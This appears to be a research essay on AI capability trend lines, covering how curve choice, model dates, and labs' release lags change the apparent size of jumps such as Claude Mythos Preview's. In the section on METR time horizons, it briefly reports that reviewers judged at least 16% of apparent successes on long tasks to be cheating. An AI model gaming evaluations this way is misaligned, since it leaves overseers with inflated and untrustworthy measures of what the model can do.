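It fitted eight curves to each version by least squares, weighting every point equally. The slowest was a single straight line. Another used two unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third was a line with at most one bend. The other five curved upward, and the steepest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date.

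A more flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch AI compared the curves on data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early part of the series, up to June 2024 for the ECI, and predicted later scores. It then added one observation at a time, refitting and predicting again until the data ran out. Its main measure, chosen in advance, was the average size of the prediction errors over the following six months. It also tested whether a different curve would rank first when it left out single models, or a tenth of the days at a time.

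Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up, and the two unconnected lines predicted best across those three. WeirdML showed none, and a single straight line described it best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML also had only about a year of scores from before the reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real break. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well, so other abilities may not have sped up as much.

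These conclusions held in all four preparations, so the 2024 speed-up is unlikely to have come from the growing number of releases, the extra weight of busy periods, or the omission of disappointing models. But all four preparations start from the same scores and release dates, so all four series would have steepened if labs had begun releasing models sooner after training.

The choice of curve particularly affects how a jump appears in the fitted trend. A line with a bend has no breaks, so it can only represent a sudden gain as faster growth that started earlier. The two separate lines in Epoch AI's September data, extended backwards, cross in February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning models came out. A bent line fitted to a jump in September would therefore tend to bend too early. The bent line that Epoch AI fitted to the ECI in an earlier analysis did bend early, in April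 2024, whereas METR's data had their break in October, with a speed-up of 40%.

The April date may be more than an artifact, though. The records of the older, non-reasoning models rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024, then by 10 points in the next 11 months. That is an average of 6 points a year over the whole period, but about 11 points a year since April 2024. Using the faster rate makes the jump from reasoning models appear smaller, because the 4.7-point gap between the two lines in September 2024 then equals five months of progress instead of nine.

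### Do researchers fill in the curve?

Researchers' incentives may explain some of the smoothness in benchmark records. Greenblatt argued this in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* (2021), using ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs that was for years the standard test of image recognition. The best score on it had improved smoothly for about seven years, although only around ten innovations seemed to account for most of the gains.

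Greenblatt's main example is batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals inside a neural network during training. It was a major advance, and later models would have been much worse without it. Yet the paper that introduced it lowered the record error rate only from 4.94% to 4.82%. Greenblatt thinks the researchers stopped improving their system once it beat the record because a larger margin would have gained them little. On this account, big ideas enter the record as small steps, and later papers add the rest of the gain. Greenblatt therefore warned against assuming that smooth progress on benchmarks would continue in a future with far more investment and different incentives.

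The argument rests largely on one case, and Greenblatt names residual networks as an exception. These networks, which let signals skip layers, seem to have beaten the previous record by a wide margin because doing so was easy. The incentive to settle for a narrow lead is probably also weaker for today's flagship models, since a company selling its model gains customers from a wide lead, while researchers publishing a paper do not.

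Readers who replied to the post disagreed about whether such incentives would prevent future jumps. One accepted that the incentives put more points on the curve but thought a jump could still happen later, particularly in the last steps before artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human abilities. Another answered that the incentives would probably be the same then, with many people working hard for even tiny improvements to an already mature technology. The same exchange raised the possibility that researchers may have overlooked some simple, powerful idea, in which case a smooth record would give no warning of it.

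## How the date given to a model changes the size of a jump: Claude Mythos Preview

An analyst who puts a model on a trend line has to choose a date for it. For most models the announcement and the public release fall on the same day, and outsiders usually know no other date. The choice was harder for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic staff had been using a version of it since about late February 2026, and the company announced it and published its test results on April 7. On April 16, Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that only a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies had Mythos Preview. The public first got a model of that class on June 9, when Anthropic released a successor, Claude Fable 5.

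### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic introduced the AECI in the system card for Mythos Preview, the document of test findings released with the announcement. It applied the two-line method of Ho and colleagues to each model's best score, leaving out models that did not beat all their predecessors. It then calculated the slope ratio, the later slope divided by the earlier one, with the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. With the break at Opus 4.5, from November 2025, progress speeds up from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, released on February 5, 2026, it speeds up from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.28.

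Both calculations use the same scores and dates, but the later line covers 134 days in the first and 61 in the second, where Mythos Preview is the only new model on it. A high score at the end of such a short line makes the slope steep. If Anthropic had announced the same model with the same score a month later, the ratio would have been just under 3 instead of 4.28.

Nine days later, the system card for Opus 4.7 included a figure that depends much less on such choices. Anthropic fitted a single line, with a slope of 13.6 points a year, through the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and measured how far the two newest models were above it. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 above, within the error of the old trend. At 13.6 points a year, 5.8 points take 0.43 years, so Mythos Preview came about five months ahead of the trend.

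The two system cards do not agree on the size of the jump. If Anthropic dated both models by their announcements, an increase of 67.4 points a year over the 61 days between them puts Mythos Preview 8.6 points above the earlier line, or six and a half months ahead. Anthropic refits the whole index for each system card, which changed the slope of the earlier line from 15.7 to 13.6 points a year. The refit alone changed the estimated lead by about a month and a half, with no change in the dates.

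Anthropic tested the slope ratio by removing groups of benchmarks and groups of models. It also refitted the index as of each past release, to check whether every model looks like a break in the trend when it is new. An upward bend remained in these tests, though its size varied a good deal. Anthropic was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could have given more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths.

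### Moving the date

The table below shows how the Opus 4.7 card's figures change when Mythos Preview gets a different date. February 24, six weeks before the announcement, stands in for "late February". The last row hypothetically assumes that the public received Mythos Preview itself on the day it got Fable 5. The slopes start from the old trend line's level on February 5, when Opus 4.6 came out.

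| Date given to Mythos Preview | Days after Opus 4.6 | Points above the old line | Months ahead | Slope since Opus 4.6 (points a year) | Slope ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 24 (internal use) | 19 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 155 | 11.4 |
| April 7 (announcement) | 61 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 48 | 3.6 |
| June 9 (public release of its class) | 124 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 24 | 1.7 |

Ordinary progress adds 1.6 points in six weeks, so using the internal date, which is six weeks earlier, raises the excess from 5.8 points to 7.4. Measured in time, the excess grows by those same six weeks, from 5.1 months to 6.5. The slope ratio more than triples, because the same gain is divided by 19 days instead of 61. An analyst who reports only the slope ratio could therefore describe the same model as a mild speed-up or an elevenfold one, depending on the date used.

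The first row of the table is not a fair comparison, however, because it mixes two kinds of date. Mythos Preview gets the date of its first internal use, while the eight models behind the trend line keep their release dates. Anthropic's staff presumably used those models before release too. If each of them had also been in use for six weeks, the whole trend line would move six weeks to the left, and the excess would go back to 5.8 points. What matters is how Mythos Preview's lag compares with the usual one:

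months ahead by internal date = months ahead by announcement + (Mythos Preview's lag − the usual lag)

Mythos Preview would be 6.0 months ahead if the usual lag were two weeks, but only 3.5 months ahead if it were three months. Anthropic has not published the lags of its earlier models, but Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thinks the company probably evaluated Mythos Preview after a longer delay than its earlier models. If so, the announcement date makes the jump look somewhat smaller than it was.

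Mixing internal and release dates can create a false jump or hide a real one. Suppose a lab improves at a steady rate and always uses a model internally for six weeks before releasing it. If someone leaks the newest model's internal date, and an analyst plots it against the release dates of earlier models, the newest model appears six weeks ahead of trend. Conversely, a model that is six weeks ahead will look on trend if the analyst plots it by release date and its predecessors by internal date. The first mistake is more likely, because people look for internal dates for the models that get the most attention.

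Moving the date back also assumes that the score stays the same, which is doubtful because the version that staff used in February was not the one that Anthropic announced in April. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between an early version and the launch version on some of its hacking tests. The size of that gap in AECI points is unknown, but later models allow a rough estimate. The blogger dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found two cases on a METR graph in which an unreleased model has the same date as a public one and a score that differs by 1.6 or 1.7 points, and takes each pair to be two checkpoints of one model. If the February version of Mythos Preview was 1.6 points weaker than the launch version, the lower score offsets the effect of the earlier date, and the excess is 5.8 points again.

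The same problem came up with a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) published its evaluation on November 9, but the observations dated from September 23 and were of an early snapshot. Plotting that snapshot by publication date would have placed it almost seven weeks too late.

### What METR's time horizon can settle

METR also tested Mythos Preview, which might have provided a second measure. It estimated the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It could not be more definite because its tasks are too short for such a model. As Todd pointed out, the longest takes a person 30 hours.

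Whether 16 hours is a jump depends on the horizon expected from the trend. METR lists Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and the horizon had been doubling about every four months. At that rate, it should have grown by half a doubling, to 17 hours, between February 5 and April 7. A model five months ahead of trend, as Mythos Preview was on Anthropic's index, would have reached about 41 hours. Both numbers fall within METR's interval. Its lower end, 8.5 hours, would put Mythos Preview four months behind the trend, and its upper end would put it nearly seven months ahead.

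With a late-February date instead, the trend predicts 13.4 hours for Mythos Preview, and the interval runs from under three months behind the trend to just over eight months ahead of it. February or March is the right date here because METR tested an early version, but the six-week correction is small compared with an interval almost eleven months wide.

The starting point is uncertain too. METR first reported about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and later lowered it to 12, a change equal to about a month of progress. METR (2026) had already warned in January that time horizons are imprecise, citing Opus 4.5, whose estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes had an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Cheating also inflates the estimates, most of all for the strongest models. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours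 to be illegitimate.

METR's estimates of the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time are more precise, because those tasks are shorter. METR put this length at 3 hours 6 minutes for the early version of Mythos Preview, and at about an hour and a half for the best public models in February and March, with an interval from 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes. The difference is slightly more than one doubling, or a little over four months of ordinary progress. If Mythos Preview is dated to its announcement, about two months of that progress was due anyway and the model was about two months ahead. If it is dated to late February, it was about three and a half months ahead. The choice of date affects this measure more than the AECI, because the jump is smaller and the six weeks between the dates are a larger share of it.

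Todd had called the 80% figure a key one to watch, and expected about six hours if METR's results kept their usual relation to the AECI. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* forecast 5.5 hours, which its author later cut to 4.6 after Anthropic refitted its scores. The actual result was well below all three forecasts. The paper's author attributes the gap to METR having tested an earlier version than the April launch version the forecast was for. Without a METR result for the launch version, it is also possible that the AECI overstated the jump.

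### Three readings of the jump

Anthropic judged that its progress had sped up in the period before Mythos Preview, but it did not know whether later models would continue the new trend. This mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which the company interprets as doubling the pace of progress. It concluded that AI had not done so here. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the gains it could identify, and they said they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. The company called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support in public because the research details are sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information.

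Its other arguments are easier to examine. In a survey, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive (geometric mean) as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of overall progress, since researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It also checked several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own, and found that each contribution was real but smaller than first thought, or of a different kind. Todd doubted the fourfold figure, citing the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6, which would speed up progress by only about a fifth.

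The argument that relies most on dates is that a slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the models that helped to build it, not what Mythos Preview itself can do for research. Opus 4.7 came out after Mythos Preview and was on the old trend line, but this is weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview sped up research. When Opus 4.7 was released on April 16, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for about seven weeks, probably too short a time to influence much of Opus 4.7's development.

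Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on the trend line, which is better evidence for the second reading, a one-off gain from scale. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that Mythos Preview was above the line because of its extra size. Todd noted that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. On this reading, the models up to Opus 4.6 and the Mythos models belong to two product lines at different levels, and the chart jumps on the date when the larger models were added. This is compatible with Anthropic's account of a human research advance, since a lab can improve its methods and enlarge its model at the same time.

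The third reading is that Mythos Preview was not much of a jump. Todd reported that outsiders had estimated its score on the public ECI at about 161, which they considered on trend. Epoch AI's September trend line, extended back to April 7, gives 159.6. By that measure, Mythos Preview was a little over a month ahead of the trend, or two and a half months ahead if dated to late February. The comparison is not neutral, because the trend line is based partly on Fable 5, which came later.

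A reader pointed out to Todd that the outside estimate and Anthropic's figure use the same data, since the outsiders had converted AECI scores to the public scale. The conversion may also have made scores at the upper end slightly too high. Todd had heard that Anthropic fixed 130 on its scale to a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than the original, which would stretch the upper end. But Anthropic's later system card for Claude Opus 5 gave the June 2024 original as the anchor. Stretching the scale would not affect the estimate of five months, because it increases the excess and the yearly rate by the same factor.

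The first and third readings can therefore both be right. Anthropic's models had been behind the field on the public index, so a jump of five months relative to Anthropic's earlier models could be a jump of about a month relative to all developers' earlier models.

### What later models did to the trend

Claude Opus 4.8 followed on May 28, and Anthropic added it to the chart using a set of 11 evaluations instead of 25. On that set, Opus 4.7 had 154.1 points, Opus 4.8 had 155.5 and Mythos Preview had 158.3. The gain from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 was about 12 points a year, close to the old rate. Mythos Preview was 4.2 points ahead of Opus 4.7, compared with about 4.5 on the larger set, so its lead did not depend on which set Anthropic used.

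Mythos 5, which Anthropic said is the same underlying model as Fable 5, came out on June 9. It scored 161.3, and the best snapshot of Mythos Preview scored 158.9 on the same refitted index. The 2.4-point gain took 63 days, and the old trend of 13.6 points a year would have produced a gain of 2.3 in that time. Mythos 5 was therefore about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic concluded that the trend had shifted upward once and then continued at its old rate, and that this was inconsistent with self-reinforcing acceleration.

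This is a reasonable reading of the two scores, but they are too uncertain to support so firm a conclusion. The 95% intervals are 157.3 to 165.4 for Mythos 5 and 156.2 to 162.8 for Mythos Preview. If the errors were independent, the change from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 could be anything from a loss of three points to a gain of almost eight. A doubled rate of progress would have produced a gain of 4.7 points, well inside that range. The range is probably narrower, because Anthropic estimates the intervals by refitting on random subsets of its benchmarks, and a subset that raises one Mythos model's score is likely to raise the other's. Even so, scores from two models nine weeks apart could not have ruled out a doubling.

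The result also depends on the dates used. If Mythos Preview is dated to late February and Mythos 5 to its release, the gap between them grows to 105 days, and the progress expected at the ordinary rate grows to 3.9 points. Mythos 5 would then seem to have lost almost a month and a half of its predecessor's lead, even though it scored higher in every version of the index. A fair comparison would require the date when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos 5.

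Opus 5 scored 162.1, and Anthropic called it statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5. It was the first Opus model above the old trend line, which Opus models had followed through Opus 4.8. This weakens the explanation that model size alone caused the gain. Anthropic saw no further change in slope but said the evidence was not conclusive.

Mythos 5.1 followed with a score of 162.0, only 0.7 points above Mythos 5. Anthropic described it as above the historical line and on roughly the same trend as the models since Mythos Preview. But it came at least seven weeks after Mythos 5, since its system card refers to a risk report from August, and the historical rate would have added about two points in that time. The models released over the summer thus stayed at the level the Mythos line had reached in spring and, if anything, lost part of their lead over the historical trend.

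After adding models that Anthropic had not released, METR estimated in its November assessment that Anthropic's scores had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. dprkay removed the trend lines from METR's graph and fitted new ones that left out the Sonnet models. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the points quite well.

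## Why labs release when they do, and how a changing lag bends the public curve

Anthropic could have released Claude Mythos Preview to everyone in April 2026 and chose not to. Companies make this choice about every model, already knowing its test scores. Analysts who fit a trend line to scores by release date usually assume that the dates don't depend on the scores. If a lab releases a model because it is much better than the last one, that assumption fails, and the chart is affected by selective timing.

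### Selective timing

People go to the doctor when they feel ill, so medical records hold many readings from bad days and few from good ones. Gasparini, Abrams and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed effects models for healthcare longitudinal data with an informative visiting process*, sort such records by what determines the date of a visit. The date of a yearly check-up doesn't depend on the patient's health, so it causes no bias. A doctor who sees an abnormal result may ask the patient to come back sooner. That timing depends on health only through results already in the record, so an analyst can allow for it. It is harder to allow for the timing when patients come because they feel unwell and skip appointments when they feel fine, since their reasons usually go unrecorded.

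A lab may rush out a model because a rival has taken the lead, in which case it is reacting to scores that everyone can see. It may also release a model because its own tests show an unusual gain, and then the timing depends on results the public hasn't seen.

Statisticians have two main ways to correct for this. The first is to weight each reading by one divided by the probability of that visit, so a reading from a time when visits were half as likely counts double. This works only if they know everything that affects the probability, and for AI releases the most important factor, the internal score, is not public. The second is to model the visits and readings together, with a hidden trait of each patient that influences both. Statisticians estimate that influence by comparing many patients, but the AI frontier has only a handful of labs. Gasparini and colleagues found only one earlier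 comparison of such methods. In it, an ordinary model that ignored the visiting process had the smallest bias, and adding regular visits reduced the bias further.

Environmental statisticians call the problem preferential sampling, a term from Diggle, Menezes and Su. *Reducing estimation bias in adaptively changing monitoring networks with preferential site selection* (2014) describes a pollution network in which the choice of monitoring sites depended on pollution levels, which made a real decline look smaller than it was. The errors can be largest when data are sparse. In the simulations of *Dynamic Population Models with Temporal Preferential Sampling to Infer Phenology* (2022), a model that ignored why observations were made when they were tended to overestimate a population's size during periods of infrequent observation.

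When a chart of AI capability connects two releases with a straight line, the line is too high if the lab had nothing better to release in between, and too low if the lab was holding back a better model.

Even a simple release rule can make public results misleading. Suppose a lab's models improve steadily by 15 points a year, and it releases one only when the gain over the last release reaches 5 points. The public sees a 5-point step every four months. Each step may look like a leap, although it is only four months of ordinary progress. If the lab's rate of progress then doubles, the steps are still 5 points but come every two months, so anyone who judges the pace by the size of the steps will miss the change.

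Frequent partial releases can instead hide a jump. If a lab makes a sudden 5-point gain and spreads it evenly across three models released a month apart, each model shows an excess of about 1.7 points. This is well below the 4.2-point threshold from the earlier examples, so the jump would look like a quarter of faster progress.

### The slope of a delayed curve

The effect of delay is easiest to see if releases are treated as continuous. Let I(t) be the level of the lab's best internal model at time t, and L the release lag. The public then has what the lab had L earlier:

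P(t) = I(t − L)

If L never changes, the public curve is the internal curve moved to the right. It has the same slope, and a jump shows up late but at full size. If L changes, the slope changes too:

public slope = internal slope × (1 − rate of change of L)

Here the internal slope is the one from the time when the model was new inside the lab, and the rate of change is in months of lag per month. Suppose the lab gains 15 points a year and its lag shrinks from six months to three over a calendar year. On January 1 the public gets a model from the previous July, and a year later it gets one from October. Fifteen months of internal progress have come out in twelve, and the public slope is 15 × 1.25 = 18.75 points a year. The same arithmetic covers the other cases:

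| Lag over the year | Internal progress released in 12 months | Public slope (points a year) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 12 months | 15 |
| Shrinks from 6 months to 3 | 15 months | 18.75 |
| Grows from 3 months to 6 | 9 months | 11.25 |
| Grows from 3 months to 15 | None | 0 |

The public curve can therefore speed up or slow down by 25% while the rate of progress inside the lab stays the same. Once the lag stops shrinking, the slope goes back to 15, but the curve stays 3.75 points above its old line. To an outsider, this looks like a one-time upward shift followed by progress at the old rate, which is also how Anthropic described its models after Mythos Preview.

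A shorter lag can explain at most some of Mythos Preview's lead. The model was about five months ahead of trend when Anthropic announced it, after some six weeks of internal use. For a shorter lag to explain the whole lead, Anthropic's earlier models would need a usual lag of about six and a half months. Staff would then have been using Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, since July 2025, which is hard to believe because the company released the weaker Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025.

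The lag can change a great deal from one release to the next. If a lab releases one model with a six-month lag and the next with a one-month lag, the second will look five months early. Five months of progress is 6.25 points, well over the threshold of 4.2, so a single hurried release can be mistaken for a jump in capability.

This kind of error is limited because a lab can't release a model before it has one. Eliminating a six-month lag can add at most six months of progress to the public curve, or 7.5 points at this rate. To make the pace appear to double, the lag would have to shrink by a month every month, so it would reach zero after six months.

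A growing lag has no such limit. Suppose a lab's internal rate has doubled to 30 points a year, and its lag grows from three months to nine over the next year. The public slope is then 30 × 0.5 = 15 points a year, the same as the old rate. Over that year, the gap between the lab's internal and public models grows from 7.5 points to 22.5, which is nearly the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Changing lags therefore don't explain a large and lasting public acceleration well, and a steady public trend is only weak evidence that labs are not accelerating.

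### What hurries or delays a release

Competition shortens the lag. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders attribute the fast releases of recent years largely to pressure from rivals, and doubt that OpenAI could still hold back a leading model for seven months. While the lag is shrinking, the public curve rises faster than capability inside the labs. Once the lag is as short as it can get, the two rise at the same rate.

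Safety testing lengthens the lag, though usually not by much. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks, but outside testers have often had about a week. If every lab went from one week of testing to four within a year, the public curve would rise 14.1 points that year instead of 15. The effect would be larger if testing delayed some models more than others. The strongest models are the most likely to alarm testers, so a model that made a real jump could be delayed the longest, and the public would see a plateau and then a leap.

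The cost of running a model can keep its best performance off the public chart. In December 2024 OpenAI showed an early version of its reasoning model o3, and the nonprofit ARC Prize tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. The model scored 76%, and 88% when it used 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* called the result a "step-function increase in AI capabilities".

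The o3 that OpenAI released the following April scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model, tuned for chat and other products and given less computing power for each answer. The comparison is also imperfect because the preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, and the released model at its high setting answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a fair score. Still, the December scores, on which ARC Prize based its claim of a sudden gain, came from a system the public never got. An analyst who plots only released models sees a much smaller rise, four months later.

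Turning a model into a product takes work that has little to do with the model's capability. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) lists building filters against misuse, designing interfaces, securing the model on partners' cloud services, and dealing with lawyers and publicity. Customers also want skills such as designing slides, which a lab doesn't need for its own research and has to train separately. If this work takes about the same time for each model, it shifts the public curve to the right without changing its slope. If it takes longer with each new model, it flattens the curve.

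A lab that wants to keep its best model from rivals has a reason to release a weaker one. In a discussion Whitfill started on the Effective Altruism Forum, the worry is that a rival could use a hypothetical GPT-8 to build GPT-9 without paying to develop the models before it. One participant expected companies to use their best models internally and sell significantly less capable ones, or very capable but narrow ones. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) gives an example of the general practice at Google, whose engineers had a coding assistant trained on the company's own data that nobody outside the company could use.

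A lab that always sells models three months behind its best has a public curve with the right slope. If a lab that had been selling its best models falls to three months behind, its public curve flattens while the lag grows. Secrecy also affects published figures. When METR assessed Anthropic's internal progress, the company said its redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

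A lab may also hold a model back because it considers the model dangerous, which produces the clearest plateau and leap in the public curve. Some of the 4.8-point gain from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Fable 5 came from the end of such a delay, since Anthropic's staff had by then been using a Mythos model for fifteen weeks. Marcus is cynical about the motive in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, where he says Anthropic played up the danger, added some guardrails and then sold the model to anyone who would pay, much as OpenAI had first called GPT-2 too dangerous to release in 2019. The curve bends the same way whether a company holds a model back out of caution or for publicity.

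Some models never come out. In November 2024 Anthropic removed its planned Claude Opus 3.5 from its website, saying it preferred to show only available models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still planned to release the model but repeatedly declined to give a timetable, according to a Bloomberg report that Willison (2024) quoted. The company never released a model of that name. When a lab cancels a model like this, outsiders can't tell from the missing release whether the model disappointed its makers or was too expensive to run. If labs mostly cancel disappointing models, a chart of released models makes their efforts look more reliably successful than they are.

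### How long the lags have been

Companies rarely disclose when their staff began to use a model. For most models, the closest available substitute is the date when outside testers first got a version, since staff must have had it by then. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects these dates from company documents and testers' reports. Claude did most of the searching and miclchen spot-checked the results, so individual entries could be wrong, but most include a quotation from the original document.

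| Model | First outside access | Public release | Minimum lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (history) | August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| GPT-4o (history) | Early March 2024 | May 13, 2024 | About 10 weeks |
| o1-mini (history) | August 28, 2024 | September 12, 2024 | 15 days |
| GPT-5 | July 10, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | 4 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 22, 2025 | September 29, 2025 | 1 week |
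| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 13, 2025 | November 24, 2025 | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | January 24, 2026 | February 5, 2026 | 12 days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2, 2026 | Later in April 2026 | 1 to 4 weeks |

The date for GPT-4 is when OpenAI began recruiting testers, which fits Buck and Anders's claim that the company finished pretraining about seven months before release. Such agreement is unusual. Buck and Anders also say that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, counting from November 2023, when an early form of the technique already existed under the name Q\*. The table gives o1-mini 15 days. Both can be true, because a lab can have an idea long before it has the model it eventually releases. The lag that bends the public curve lies somewhere between the two figures.

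Companies' own remarks can be just as imprecise. Amodei said in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. The company had released one version in June 2024 and another in October, so his remark is consistent with a lag of anywhere from two to nine months between training and release.

These dates help test whether labs created the apparent speed-up of 2024 just by releasing models sooner. At OpenAI, the time from first outside access to release fell by about four and a half months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Most of that drop came before the speed-up, so it would have made the slow period look faster than it was. GPT-4o's lag was only about two and a half months. Cutting it to zero by September 2026 would have raised the public slope after GPT-4o by less than a tenth, while Epoch AI's estimate of the frontier's pace nearly doubled. The evidence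 covers one company and only the part of the lag that outside testers could see. A hidden lag of a year or more in early 2024 would have left more room to cut, but eliminating a full year of lag by September 2026 would have raised the slope by only about 43%.

Labs have waited longer to release models that they built or kept for a special purpose. In the summer of 2025 an OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and Delaney and Acharya wrote in late August that the public would not get it for months, although GPT-5 had just come out. On October 6, 2026, about a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published a large set of new mathematical results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and credited them to an "internal frontier model". Proofs like these show outsiders that a stronger model exists but don't give them a score to put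 on a trend line.

### Will the lag grow?

People who follow the labs disagree about whether the recent short lags will last. Buck and Anders estimate that working inside a leading AI company is worth about as much as seeing two and a half months into the future. That figure covers everything an employee learns, including how the company trains its models to behave, so it doesn't estimate the release lag. On capabilities alone, they think staff no longer find out much sooner than outsiders, because companies release models fairly soon after training and testing them. They wrote this before the release of Fable 5, when Anthropic had no plans to release Mythos Preview. They treated Mythos Preview as only a partial exception because Anthropic had published its scores.

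The growing number of releases means the public curve is sampled more finely, but it doesn't necessarily shorten the lag, which determines how old the samples are. A lab could release a new model every week while its public models stay six months behind its best internal one.

Patel expects the lag to grow because a leading lab will have more to lose and less to gain by releasing its best model. Preparing a model for the public takes people and computing power that could go into building its successor. Once models can do whole white-collar jobs, each release may also provoke public anger or government action, which a lab can avoid by using the model only internally. And a company that expects to reach superintelligence first may care little about revenue from its current models.

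Patel cites a leaked letter from the investment firm Situational Awareness as evidence that this has begun. The firm estimates that Anthropic's own staff and systems account for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026, and that more than 70% of the company's computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, quotes the passage and finds the essay as a whole very convincing. The estimates come from an investor, not from Anthropic. They also imply that customers still account for about two thirds of Claude's use, which gives Anthropic a strong reason to keep releasing models. The letter therefore supports Patel's claim about the direction of the incentives better than a claim that the lag has already grown.

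Buck and Anders also expect the lag to grow if one company pulls clearly ahead, for instance because its AI is speeding up its research. The remaining disagreement is over how large a lead a company needs before it can delay a release. A lab gains little by hiding a model once a rival sells one as good, so its lead roughly limits how long it benefits from secrecy. In Ho and colleagues' 2025 data, four or five months separated the first model from the tenth. Leads between the top few companies would be smaller, which fits the short lags in the table. But the data cover only public models, so a company that withholds its best model has a larger lead than they show.

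Patel also points out that when progress speeds up, a lag of the same length covers more of it. A three-month lag amounts to 3.75 points when progress is 15 points a year and 7.5 points when it is 30. A commenter in the forum thread *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* applied this to the steps between releases, expecting progress to feel continuous inside AI companies and discontinuous outside them. With a release every two months, each step would be 2.5 points at the present rate and 10 points at four times that rate. Acceleration alone would make the steps larger, without any jump inside the lab.

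Safety concerns could lengthen the lag even in a close race. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report of November 24, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release, and that many employees no longer believed it could be done. Some people at the companies were discussing whether to keep frontier models for internal use only, or even whether to train new ones at all.

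The report is good evidence that these arguments are happening, but much weaker evidence about the size of the gap, because its sources are anonymous and "far more powerful" can't be converted into points or months. Neither company announced an end to public releases. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

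A delay before pretraining flattens both the internal and public curves and leaves the lag between them unchanged. A delay after training flattens only the public curve. An outsider who saw releases slow down in 2027 could not tell from the scores which kind of delay had happened.

If labs do stop selling their best models, they may still sell products built on them. According to Mills, some people see this as a way to keep the most capable systems inside the companies while customers in business, science and mathematics get the benefit. Buck and Anders had already noted that labs were moving toward finished applications, which reveal less about the underlying model and earn higher margins. Such products would be hard to run through the dozens of tests behind an index like Epoch AI's. The public curve would follow only the weaker models that labs still offered for general use, and it could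 stay smooth even if the best ones suddenly improved.

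## What measurements of unreleased models have shown

Outsiders could account for changes in the release lag if labs published dated scores for their unreleased models. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made some such figures public. The most extensive came from METR, which Anthropic allowed inside the company to assess how much AI was speeding up research there.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

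METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over those eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews. METR also reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyze the data.

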